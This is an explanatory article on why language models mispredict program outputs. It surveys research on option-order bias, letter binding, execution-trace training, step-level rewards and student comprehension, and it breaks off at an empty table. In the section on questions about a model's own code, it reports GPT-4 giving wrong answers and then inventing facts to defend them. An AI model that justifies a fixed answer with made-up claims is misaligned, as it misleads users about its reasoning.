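Researchers often take the most probable letter at the start of a model's reply as the model's choice, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) does. To choose well, the model must link each option's wording to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this ability "multiple choice symbol binding". The paper suggests that training on code improves this ability, because code also links symbols to contents, as when a program picks a list item by its index.

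Two small models choose an option before they work out its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B school science questions and a trivial task about colours. They trained probes to identify the chosen option from the models' internal values, then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the chosen text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter but no longer the position of the text.

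Wong and colleagues also copied the values that the probes relied on from one run into another. Copying them at the end of the options had almost no effect on the answer, but copying them at the opening bracket just before the letter had a strong effect. The early signal may therefore reflect the decision without controlling which letter the model gives. None of the questions were about code, and larger models may work differently.

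### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The probabilities of the option letters at the start of a reply don't always reliably predict what the model would write. A chat model may be most likely to begin with "Sure", in which case a researcher who compares only the letters is comparing openings the model was unlikely to produce.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared scoring models by the likeliest letter for the first token with scoring them by their written answer. They used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For Llama 2 7B, the letter and the written answer differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral, the two differed on only 9.0% of questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger accuracy gap for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first token and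 50.8% by written answer.

The prompt can also bias a model towards one letter. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question with the answer "C", and C then became its most likely first letter about 85% of the time. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-letter choices when the researchers shuffled the options.

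This disagreement can't explain the original case, because ChatGPT's B was a written answer. But it means some published scores, especially for older open models, understate how well the models could answer.

### Position, letter and number of options

Order sensitivity means that a model's choice changes when the same options appear in a different order. The model may tend to pick a certain position in the list, such as the first, or a certain letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the token "A" might be more common in English than "D". Its test found that some models avoided D, but could not show whether the letter or its position was the cause, because each letter always appeared in the same position.

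These effects were large in 2023 and 2024. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the option orders that most helped and most hurt a model on each question. On logic puzzles with three options, text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model from the study of 530 course questions, scored 64.0% in the original order. It scored 98.7% with the best orders and 24.6% with the worst, so whether it was right depended on the order for about three quarters of the puzzles. GPT-4's range was much narrower, from 84.2% to 97.3%.

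Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that a model is easiest to sway when it is unsure between its top two or three options. In line with this, the range was wider on tasks where the models made more errors. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found that ten open models lost 6% to 27% of their scores when they had to choose correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one. Scores can't rise under this rule, and lucky guesses alone would cause some loss. The losses were largest on problem-solving subjects such as mathematics, where a model is less likely to know the answer without working it out.

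*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) finds that order sensitivity grows with the number of options. This is partly arithmetic, since two options have 2 possible orders and four have 24, and a measure such as worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order. But having fewer options doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka kept only the two or three most likely options, accuracy hardly changed.

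It is unclear which option these preferences would have led ChatGPT to choose. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT models tended to choose the first of four options most often, which would have favoured the correct answer, A.

Results from an experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo are more mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, made D the correct option every time and swapped A and B, so that B came first. On three of the four sets of questions, B made up 27% to 35% of the model's wrong choices when it came second and 52% to 83% when it came first. On the fourth set, randomly generated arithmetic, it made up about 60% in either place. This last result looks more like a preference for the letter B, although the script that generated the questions may also have made the second option more tempting.

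### Order sensitivity in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option of every MMLU question to A, then B, C and D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. The models ran without a reasoning mode, and the prompt for the last column included "Let's think step by step".

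| Model | Immediate answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Working in steps before answering narrowed the gap for most models. Larger models didn't have narrower gaps as consistently as the paper's summary suggests, since Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when answering immediately. Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in reasoning mode, and they describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias.

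A model can be about equally accurate whether the correct option is at A, B, C or D and still change its answers to many questions when the options are reordered, because the changes can cancel out. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) therefore also measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model doesn't choose the same option text in every rotation of the list. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6% and became much more even across positions, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

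A model can also become less sensitive to the order of the options without becoming more accurate. In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, GPT-4.1 mini first answered in its own words without seeing the options, then matched that answer to one of them. The flip rate fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. The researchers kept the free answer fixed while they rotated the options, so the remaining flips must have come from the matching step or from random variation in the model's replies.

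Matching can also lose correct answers. When Hanna and Feng replaced the model in the second step with a program that compares the wording of the texts, the flip rate was zero by design, but accuracy fell to 46.7%, which shows that stable answers can still be wrong. With the same program, accuracy was 83.4% if the model saw the options before writing its answer. The difference is likely because, without the options, the model often worded the correct answer differently from the matching option. The study covers four small models and no code questions.

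### Moving the correct option in questions about code

Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024) tested in *CodeMMLU* whether the order of the options affects how models answer questions about code. CodeMMLU contains nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions about software, but this test used only the roughly 160 on code completion. Each describes a programming problem from HumanEval and offers four pieces of code, one of which solves it. The researchers placed the correct piece at A, B, C and D in turn.

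They report that accuracy dropped by 25% on average with the correct option at A and rose by about 15% with it at B. The original question also had its correct option at A, so this might seem to explain ChatGPT's mistake. The scores for individual models make that less likely:

| Model | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.2% | 43.3% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
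| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 78.1% | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 0.0% | 90.2% | 14.0% | 0.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 15.9% |
| Average of the 7 OpenAI and Anthropic models | 72.4% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| Average of the 10 open models | 8.7% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 35.9% |

The drop at A comes entirely from the open models, most of which specialize in code. CodeLlama 7B Python chose B almost regardless of the code, so its scores are weak evidence of whether it understood the programs. These results also suggest that training on code is not enough to make a model good at symbol binding.

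GPT-3.5-turbo, the tested model most similar to the original ChatGPT, was more accurate when the correct option was A than when it was B. A strong preference for B should have produced the opposite result. But choosing between four pieces of code is a different task from predicting an output with two options, and a single answer from ChatGPT can't show a preference for any letter.

The test is more informative about the gap between writing code and answering questions about it. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found that models which wrote a correct solution to a HumanEval problem often failed to pick the correct one from a list, and they question whether such models truly understand the code. For the open models, the multiple-choice format explains these failures at least as well as a lack of understanding does. Phind-CodeLlama 34B solved 72.0% of the problems when it wrote the code itself, but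 it picked the right solution 6.1% of the time when that solution was option A and 90.9% of the time when it was option B.

### Questions about programs that a model wrote

Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, tested something closer to the original mismatch by asking a model about code it had written. GPT-3.5 wrote ten different solutions to each of six beginners' exercises, such as returning the longest word in a string. All 60 programs passed their exercises' tests. Software then generated 399 multiple-choice questions from the programs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to answer each question and explain. GPT-3.5 wrote all the programs, so only its answers are about its own code.

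| Question about the program | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names are a function's parameters? | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Which names are variables? | 60 | 73% | 98% |
| What is the last line inside a loop? | 50 | 40% | 72% |
| On which line does the program create a variable? | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| What role does a variable play? | 47 | 83% | 91% |
| What is a line for? | 16 | 88% | 100% |
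| How many times does a loop run for a given input? | 50 | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does a variable take, in order, for a given input? | 56 | 55% | 70% |
| All questions | 399 | 69% | 88% |

Only the last two kinds of question require tracing the code as it runs. GPT-3.5 answered about 61% of these 106 questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 77%. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on finding the last line of a loop, which requires counting lines but no tracing. A model can therefore write a working program and still fail a question about it for reasons that have little to do with what the program does.

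Neither model was consistently better at tracing. On one exercise, GPT-3.5 answered 80% of the questions about a variable's values correctly and GPT-4 answered 20%. On another, GPT-4 scored 60% and GPT-3.5 scored 10%. Each exercise had at most ten such questions, so these differences are uncertain.

For each wrong answer, the researchers identified the decisive error, meaning the first thing that made the explanation wrong:

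| Decisive error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing steps of the run incorrectly | 31 | 10 |
| Miscounting lines | 30 | 13 |
| Answering a somewhat different question | 12 | 6 |
| Giving a valid explanation, then a wrong answer | 9 | 0 |
| Explaining in too little detail | 9 | 2 |
| Giving a wrong answer, then a valid explanation | 8 | 1 |
| Giving no explanation | 8 | 0 |
| Mistaking one element of code for another | 6 | 0 |
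| Giving an answer that was not an option | 5 | 0 |
| Giving a wrong answer, then inventing facts to defend it | 3 | 14 |

These counts are approximate. Two researchers first labelled the same 54 answers separately, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.501 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About half of their disagreements came from reading one definition differently, which they settled before labelling the rest. The paper also gives both 47 and 49 as the number of GPT-4's wrong answers, though its scores by question type imply 47.

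The nine cases in which GPT-3.5 gave a valid explanation and then a wrong answer are a stronger form of ChatGPT's mismatch, because these explanations contained everything needed to answer, whereas ChatGPT's described the lines without giving the length of "0". The failure must have come after the reasoning, when the model chose or named the option. This happened on only about 2% of all questions. The software sampled tokens at random, with a temperature of 1, so some of the nine errors may have been due to chance and a second attempt would have corrected them.

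GPT-4 almost always gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not improve the answer. The answer could also distort the explanation. In one example, a loop starts on line 4 and ends on line 7. GPT-4 answered that it ends on line 6, then wrote that lines 6 and 7 are inside the loop, and still concluded that the loop ends on line 6. Lehtinen and colleagues think that GPT-4 treats its first answer as fixed and then justifies it "no matter what". Ten of the 14 cases with invented facts concerned the values of a variable, where answering immediately is hardest.

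In a small informal test by the researchers, explaining each option before answering seemed to give better results. That fits the evidence that written steps help when they come before the answer, but the paper reports no scores for this test.

### A diagnostic for the original question

Five versions of the original question would help to separate these explanations:

1. The original order, "A. 0.0" and "B. Very bad input...", with the letter as the whole reply.
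2. The swapped order, "A. Very bad input..." and "B. 0.0", again with only the letter.
3. The original order, with an instruction to work through the program before naming a letter.
4. The swapped order with the same instruction.
5. No options, with an instruction to reply only with what the program prints.

Each version needs repeating, with a new conversation for each attempt so that earlier answers can't influence it. A model that chose between the two options with equal probability would pick the same one at least 15 times in 20 attempts in only about 4% of tests.

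The table lists the usual answer to each version, with "message" standing for "Very bad input...":

| Letter only, original order | Letter only, swapped order | Steps first, both orders | No options | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| message (B) | message (A) | 0.0 | message | Without written steps, the model doesn't work out the result and follows the cue from the error handler |
| message (B) | message (A) | 0.0 | 0.0 | The model can work out the result immediately, but seeing the message among the options draws it away |
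| message (B) | 0.0 (B) | 0.0 | 0.0 | The model can work out the result, but a preference for B or for the second place decides its choice |
| message (B) | 0.0 (B) | 0.0 | message | The model gets the result wrong without steps, and a preference for B or the second place can override even that |
| message (B) | message (A) | message | message | The mistake survives written steps, which should show where it arises |
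| 0.0 (A) | 0.0 (B) | 0.0 | 0.0 | The model answers correctly in every version |

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose a model chooses the message in 90% of attempts when it is option B and in 30% when it is option A. The average, 60%, measures how strongly the model favours the message itself. Half the difference, 30 percentage points, measures how strongly it favours the letter B or the second position. A researcher could separate the effect of the letter from that of the position by listing the option labelled B first.

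Evaluators need to read the written steps as well as score them. If the steps reach 0.0 but the model picks the letter for the message, it has made the same kind of mistake as GPT-3.5 did in its nine valid explanations. If the steps give the length of "0" as 0, the model traced the code incorrectly.

In the version without options, a reply of 0 should be counted separately, because it would show that the model found the right value but missed the rule that division in Python gives a float, which option A reveals. Options can help in other ways too. In a 2024 study, Li, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and a smaller model 100 medical questions in both formats, and all three scored higher with options. A model that fails only the open version may therefore have guessed on the multiple-choice version or used the options as hints.

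The only published result for the original ChatGPT is one answer of B, with the options in their original order. This result is consistent with every row of the table except the last.

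## Training models to predict what programs do

Savelka and colleagues suspected that GPT models were trained on plenty of code and explanations but few records of programs running. If that shortage caused mistakes like ChatGPT's, training on more of these records should make models better at predicting what programs output. Researchers have since tried this on a large scale.

### A training example made from a run

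The division at the heart of the original program fits into a function of three lines:

```python
def f(value):
    n = len(value)
    return int(value) / n
```

As ordinary training text, these lines help a model learn what code looks like, but they don't give the length of any particular string. To make a trace, a researcher runs the function on one input, such as "0", and records the program state at each step:

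| Event | Recorded values | Line of code |
|---|---|---|
| The function starts | `value` is "0" | `def f(value):` |
| Next line | `value` is unchanged | `n = len(value)` |
| Next line | `value` is unchanged, `n` is 1 | `return int(value) / n` |
| The function returns | the result is 0.0 | `return int(value) / n` |

During training, the model gets the code and the input and predicts the rest of the trace token by token. If it gives the length of "0" as 0, training now corrects that specific mistake. Traces can also record errors, such as the `ValueError` that an empty string causes here.

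The table follows the format of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta released in September 2025. In *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) describes tracing more than 120 million Python functions, solutions to contest problems, and the tests of real software projects. Another language model rewrote many of the traces in plain English, and the team discarded any rewrite that ended in the wrong output. The team used most of this material in "mid-training", a stage between general training on text and training to follow instructions.

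### What the traces improved

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the Meta team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same 6 trillion tokens, then on another trillion from different mixtures. The team tested them on CRUXEval's short functions and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix as an agent.

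| Data added to the mixture | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and Python traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, Python traces and agents' work sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but left software repair almost unchanged. Pull requests and agents' sessions each improved repair by about 4 points but barely affected output prediction. These results suggest that predicting a run and changing code are partly separate skills, and *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites them as a reason to measure the two separately. They also make ChatGPT's mismatch less surprising, since a model could become good at writing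 programs without becoming as good at working out what they print.

The repair score may have stayed the same for other reasons. An agent has to find the right file, use its tools correctly and make a valid edit, so a weakness in any of these could hide a better understanding of how code runs. The agent can also run the code instead of predicting its output. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the comparison could easily miss a small gain.

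The large gain on CRUXEval may partly reflect practice with the format, because both the traces and the test pair a Python function with a specific input and result. The smaller improvement in finding inputs, from 45.8% to 51.5%, suggests that training helped most on questions that closely resembled the training data. The team measured CRUXEval before the models' instruction training and SWE-bench after it, so the two columns describe the models at different stages.

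Repairing a large project is also very different from writing a few lines from a description, as ChatGPT did. A closer test would compare how well models trained with and without traces explain a short program, write it and predict its output. If training on traces improved only the predictions, that would be good evidence for Savelka and colleagues' explanation.

### Written steps still help after trace training

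The full 32-billion-parameter model could answer CRUXEval's output questions in several ways:

| How the model answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Immediately, in the usual question format | 66.6% |
| Immediately, as the last entry of a trace | 58.1% |
| After writing out the full trace | 87.7% |
| After reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

Trace training therefore didn't teach the model to do the whole calculation reliably without writing out the steps. How much written steps help is uncertain, because another comparison in *CWM* gives 83.4% for the model without reasoning and doesn't explain why this differs from the earlier figure. Both figures are still below the scores with written steps.

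Ordinary language did better than full traces but used an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497. One reason may be that a trace leaves no room for intermediate steps within a line. In one example, a function receives the strings "hosu" and "o", and its first line is `i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`. The model had to give `i` in one step and wrote 1 instead of 0, which led to the wrong output, "osu". In ordinary language, it calculated the index as 1, the length as 4, the quotient as 1 and the difference as 0, then correctly answered "hosu". The division line in the original program also combines several operations, so a model that traces it line by line could make the same kind of mistake.

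Traces worked better in another example, where a loop keeps inserting items into the list it reads from. When reasoning in ordinary language, the model correctly wrote that the list began with four 1s, but then took the fourth item to be 3. With the full trace, which records the list after each insertion, the model answered correctly.

A trace covers one run, so it can't directly show what is true for every input. To know that no input can trigger the error message in the original program, a reader has to reason about all possible runs. The Meta team tested a similar ability by asking the model whether each of 230 small programs eventually stops for every input. If the model answered no, it had to give an input for which the program never stops.

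Code World Model scored 37% when it answered immediately, worse than the 50% it would have got by always saying that the program stops. With reasoning it reached about 94%, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size without Meta's trace training. Training on individual runs gave no visible advantage on this question about all inputs.

### Rewards for intermediate values

Models can also learn to predict what programs do through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If only the final answer is scored, an attempt that gets an intermediate value wrong but still reaches the right answer can score as high as one that follows the program correctly.

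*StepCodeReasoner* addresses this by adding print statements to the code. A language model inserts them after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns, but not inside loops, where they could produce too much text. For each print statement, the model in training reasons about the code and predicts the printed value, and software compares the prediction with a real run. A correct prediction earns extra credit if later ones are correct too. If r is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one, this part of the learning signal for step i is

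rᵢ × (1 + the average of the later r values).

For example, a correct first value followed by two correct values and one wrong one gets 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. Another part of the signal compares each step with the same step in other attempts at the problem.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in this way and compared it with models that had learned from other rewards. These are the scores on CRUXEval's output questions:

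| Model | Intermediate values correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before this training | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner-7B, rewarded for final answers | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Closest control, also rewarded for final answers | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner, rewarded for both | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The gap between the columns gives a rough minimum for how often a model reached the right answer with a wrong intermediate value. CodeReasoner got 36.5% of the intermediate values wrong, so if every problem counts equally, at least 36.5% of the problems contained a wrong value. It got the final answer wrong on 14.4% of the problems, which leaves at least 22% with a right answer and a wrong intermediate value. The minimum is about 18% for the closest control and 11% for StepCodeReasoner.

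CodeReasoner had not trained on this print format and may have gotten some values wrong as a result. The control had first learned from examples with intermediate values, so its result is better evidence that rewarding only answers leaves many steps wrong. The paper gives the control's accuracy on final answers as 84.5% in one place and 88.0% in another, so rewarding the steps improved that accuracy by either 7.1 or 3.6 percentage points.

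The benefit also depended on having the model predict the printed values when it was tested. StepCodeReasoner averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval's output and input questions with the print statements, but 84.8% without them, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. The model seems mainly to have learned to use the written values well, since its advantage over CodeReasoner disappears without them, though the researchers take the 84.8% score as a sign that it has "internalized" how programs run.

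### Stopping the reward at the first mistake

A stricter approach comes from Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CodeThinker, divides a program into blocks and has the model give the variables' values after each one. A loop counts as a single block. The reward for the steps is

2 × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₁δ₂ + w₃δ₁δ₂δ₃ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + ...).

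Here δ is 1 if a block and its values are correct and 0 otherwise, and the weight w is larger for blocks with more possible paths. Because the δs are multiplied, one mistake removes the reward for every later block. A correct final answer earns another 2 points only if all the blocks are correct. In a program with three equally weighted blocks, a model that gets only the second one wrong receives about 0.67 out of 4 points, even if its final answer is right.

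This discourages a model from writing a faulty trace and then guessing the answer, but it can also deny credit for correct work. For instance, the string's length and its value as a number don't depend on each other, but if they were in separate blocks, a wrong length in the first would cancel the credit for a correct conversion in the second.

Qin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the programming site LeetCode. It averaged 82.57% on three output prediction tests, compared with 79.20% for the best alternative, CodeReasoner. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding final answers. The model averaged 72.68% without reinforcement learning and 80.56% with a simplified version that rewarded only final answers. Adding rewards for steps raised the average to 81.48%, and the rest of the improvement came from a sampling method that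 devotes more attempts to the most promising partial traces.

The traces improved much more. The average share of blocks that the model completed before its first mistake rose from 14.62% to 55.08%. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method teaches the model to reason in sequence. They also conclude that it prevents right answers based on wrong steps, which is too strong because, by the same calculation as before, at least 27% of the problems must still have combined a right answer with an imperfect trace. Some of these traces may have failed only because the model divided the program into blocks incorrectly.

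The experiments with traces and step rewards all improved output prediction far more than they improved writing or repairing code:

| Training added | Output prediction, before and after | Writing or repairing code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Python traces in Meta's 8-billion-parameter model | 44.6% → 73.9% | 18.6% → 18.4% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 75.2% → 91.6% | 63.4% → 64.8% |
| CodeThinker | 70.4% → 82.6% | 72.2% → 72.4% |

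The rows use different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable. StepCodeReasoner and CodeThinker didn't train on writing programs and, unsurprisingly, improved most at the task they practised. CodeThinker didn't train on mathematics either, yet its average score on mathematical problems rose by 5.33 points. What it learned seems to have carried over better to step-by-step calculation than to writing code. It also reasoned at greater length after training, which may have helped with mathematics.

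### Learning from occasional printed values

Full traces are rare in ordinary text, but tutorials and logs often show a few printed values. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from such partial information. They created transcripts of Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and print statements occasionally reveal some of them. To predict a printed value, the model has to keep track of the earlier rearrangements.

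The researchers first trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer pretrained on general text, on transcripts with 64 commands. When each command only swapped two variables, the model learned well from frequent print statements, but its accuracy fell quickly as they became rarer. When commands could rearrange all five variables at once, the model failed to learn the task if any command lacked a print statement.

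A different kind of network did much better. A linear recurrent network carries a state forward and updates it after each token, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from the whole transcript. In the version that succeeded, called DeltaNet, part of the update multiplies the state by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. If β can be as large as 2, a suitable k makes this matrix swap two stored values. For two values, with k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

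| | Old first value | Old second value |
|---|---|---|
| New first value | 0 | 1 |
| New second value | 1 | 0 |

DeltaNet trained on at most 64 commands, with print statements no more than eight commands apart, but it also handled 128 commands with a print statement only every sixteen. A transformer of the same size and a DeltaNet limited to β values of at most 1 did not learn to do this. In the successful network, one component consistently used β values near 2, and restricting that component alone sharply reduced accuracy.

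Training on more records of runs may not be enough, because some records are much more useful than others and the network's design affects how much it can learn from sparse ones. But the limits that Siems and colleagues found apply to long chains of updates, so they are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's mistake on such a short program.

Real code is also less transparent than these transcripts. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, a reader can't know which variable holds which value until a later print statement reveals it. The researchers show that linear recurrent networks can have difficulty tracking several possibilities at once, so their success in this experiment may not carry over to ordinary programs.

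### Training a model's judgements to agree with its answers

Another line of research aims to reduce contradictions between a model's own responses. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The researchers call the model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases where the two responses agree.

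Across five kinds of task, none involving code, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 79.1%, where chance would give about 50%. The researchers then collected pairs of responses from a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, and trained it on the pairs that agreed. Its consistency over six tasks rose from 60% to 93%. This method doesn't need people to supply correct answers, but a model can be consistent and still wrong, as it would be if it predicted "Very bad input..." and then chose option B.

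In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, refined the idea. A model may judge "myocardial infarction" to be a correct answer but rarely produce it, simply because "heart attack" is the more common term. Their method therefore corrects for how common a response is:

corrected score = log p(response | request for a correct answer) − log p(response | request for an incorrect answer).

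Training then brings the order of these scores closer to the order in which the model itself judges the responses. On programming and instruction-following tasks, this raised the correlation between scores and judgements by up to 0.27 over the best earlier method. The researchers chose tasks on which models judge answers better than they produce them. ChatGPT had the opposite problem with the original program. It wrote the program correctly but then chose the wrong answer to a question about it. The programming task is also about whether a program is correct, not what it prints for a given input.

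ChatGPT's mistake may not have been a failure of this kind of consistency. The published example doesn't include an open question about what the program prints, so there is no free-form answer to compare with option B. If ChatGPT would also have answered "Very bad input..." to an open question, consistency training would have had no disagreement to correct.

### GPT-4's success remains unexplained

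GPT-4 answered the original question correctly in 2023, before any of the trace and step-reward experiments described here. It also did much better than GPT-3.5 on the course questions about output, so its improvement was not limited to one question. OpenAI has not publicly documented training GPT-4 on execution traces, or rewarding it for intermediate values or for consistency between its answers and judgements.

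Such training could still have happened. GPT-4 might also have learned enough from the printed results in tutorials and forum posts, or it might have been more capable and made better use of the same kinds of text as GPT-3.5. The later experiments show that traces can improve output prediction, but they do not show that a lack of traces caused ChatGPT's mistake. Testing that would require training two versions of GPT-3.5 that differ only in how many program runs they learn from, and only OpenAI has the data and the model to do it.

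## What the failure shows about understanding

According to Savelka and colleagues, a person who chose B would "clearly demonstrate a lack of understanding" of the program. But a person who explained the program as ChatGPT did, or wrote the code it wrote, would seem to understand the program well. Since these usual signs of understanding conflict, at least one of them must be less reliable in a language model than in a person, and the explanation is the obvious candidate.

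### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. ChatGPT correctly explained every line of the program.
2. It wrote a program with the same behaviour.
3. Anyone who understands the program well enough to do both can say what it prints for the input 0.
4. ChatGPT could not say what it prints for the input 0.
5. So ChatGPT's explanation is not evidence of the understanding that the same explanation would show in a person.

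The published screenshots support the first two steps, although neither task required ChatGPT to work out a value. A model that has seen many short programs with `try` and `except` may write another largely by following the pattern.

The fourth step goes beyond the evidence, which is a single wrong answer. A person who misreads a question once still has the ability to answer it.

The third step is the hardest to defend, and it is stronger than the conclusion requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the people who can explain and write the program also predict its output, compared with 60% of those who can't. A good explanation would then be useful but inconclusive evidence about a person. If the figures for a language model were 65% and 60%, its explanation would be nearly worthless as evidence, and the conclusion would hold. No published study appears to have measured the real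 figures for people and models on the same programs, and one wrong answer isn't enough to estimate them for ChatGPT.

### Students who miss questions about their own programs

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland have tested whether people who can write a program can also answer questions about it, which is part of the third step. They ask students about code the students have just submitted.

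Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked adults in an online JavaScript course open questions about programs they had written. In one exercise, students wrote two loops, one inside the other, to print a countdown for each of three rockets. Of the 66 students whose program passed every test, 20 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer about what at least one of the loops does. Several said the inner loop prints "Lift off!", although that line comes after the inner loop. In an exercise on functions, 27 of 72 students with working programs missed at least one question.

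Two later studies used multiple-choice questions that software generated from each student's program. Lehtinen, Haaranen and Leinonen (2023), in *Automated Questionnaires About Students' JavaScript Programs*, questioned students on an introductory course after their programs had passed all the tests. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, questioned 291 engineering students who had passed a first course in Python. These students had to write a program that averaged rainfall figures and ignored invalid input. The researchers kept the questions simple, but 27% of the students got at least one wrong.

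| Course | Question about the student's own program | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | What is the function called? | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| JavaScript | What value does the parameter have when the function starts? | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| JavaScript | Which values does a variable take, in order, during a countdown? | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| JavaScript | The same question about a program that repeats a musical note | 10 of 18 (56%) |
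| Python | Which of these are variable names? | 249 of 291 (86%) |
| Python | From which line can the program jump to the error handler? | 207 of 243 (85%) |
| Python | What is the purpose of a condition that prevents division by zero? | 54 of 57 (95%) |

The most common mistake on the countdown question was leaving out the variable's last value, which in a typical solution is the -1 that makes the loop stop. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen and colleagues report student success rates of 30% to 50% on such tracing questions across several studies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better on the programs that GPT-3.5 had written, although the programs and the wording of the questions differed from those in the student studies.

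The question about the error handler is the closest to ChatGPT's. In most of the rainfall programs, the handler catches the error that `int()` or `float()` raises when the user types letters. Of the 36 students who answered incorrectly, 33 chose the `try` line, which can't raise an error. They seem to have known which block the handler belongs to, but not which statement in it could fail.

These scores may understate what the students knew. On the JavaScript course, students could keep choosing answers until they got one right, so some first choices were probably careless. The researchers describe one student who needed eight editing sessions to get the countdown working but then answered every question about it correctly. Another student passed the tests for an exercise with an incomplete solution, because the tests didn't cover the case where it failed. So even without these scores, a working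 program would be an uncertain sign that the student understood it.

So writing a correct program doesn't guarantee that a person can trace it. But the third step concerns people who can both write a program and explain it line by line, and none of these studies singled them out. Many of the students who missed a question might have explained their code badly too, so the studies leave open whether a person who explains every line correctly would also get the output right.

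### Describing the lines without seeing what they do together

Explaining a program can mean describing its lines or saying what they accomplish together. Lister, Simon and colleagues (2006), in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, studied this difference with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a scale from education research for how well a response connects the parts of a problem. The examples here apply its five levels to the division program:

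| Level | What the response shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
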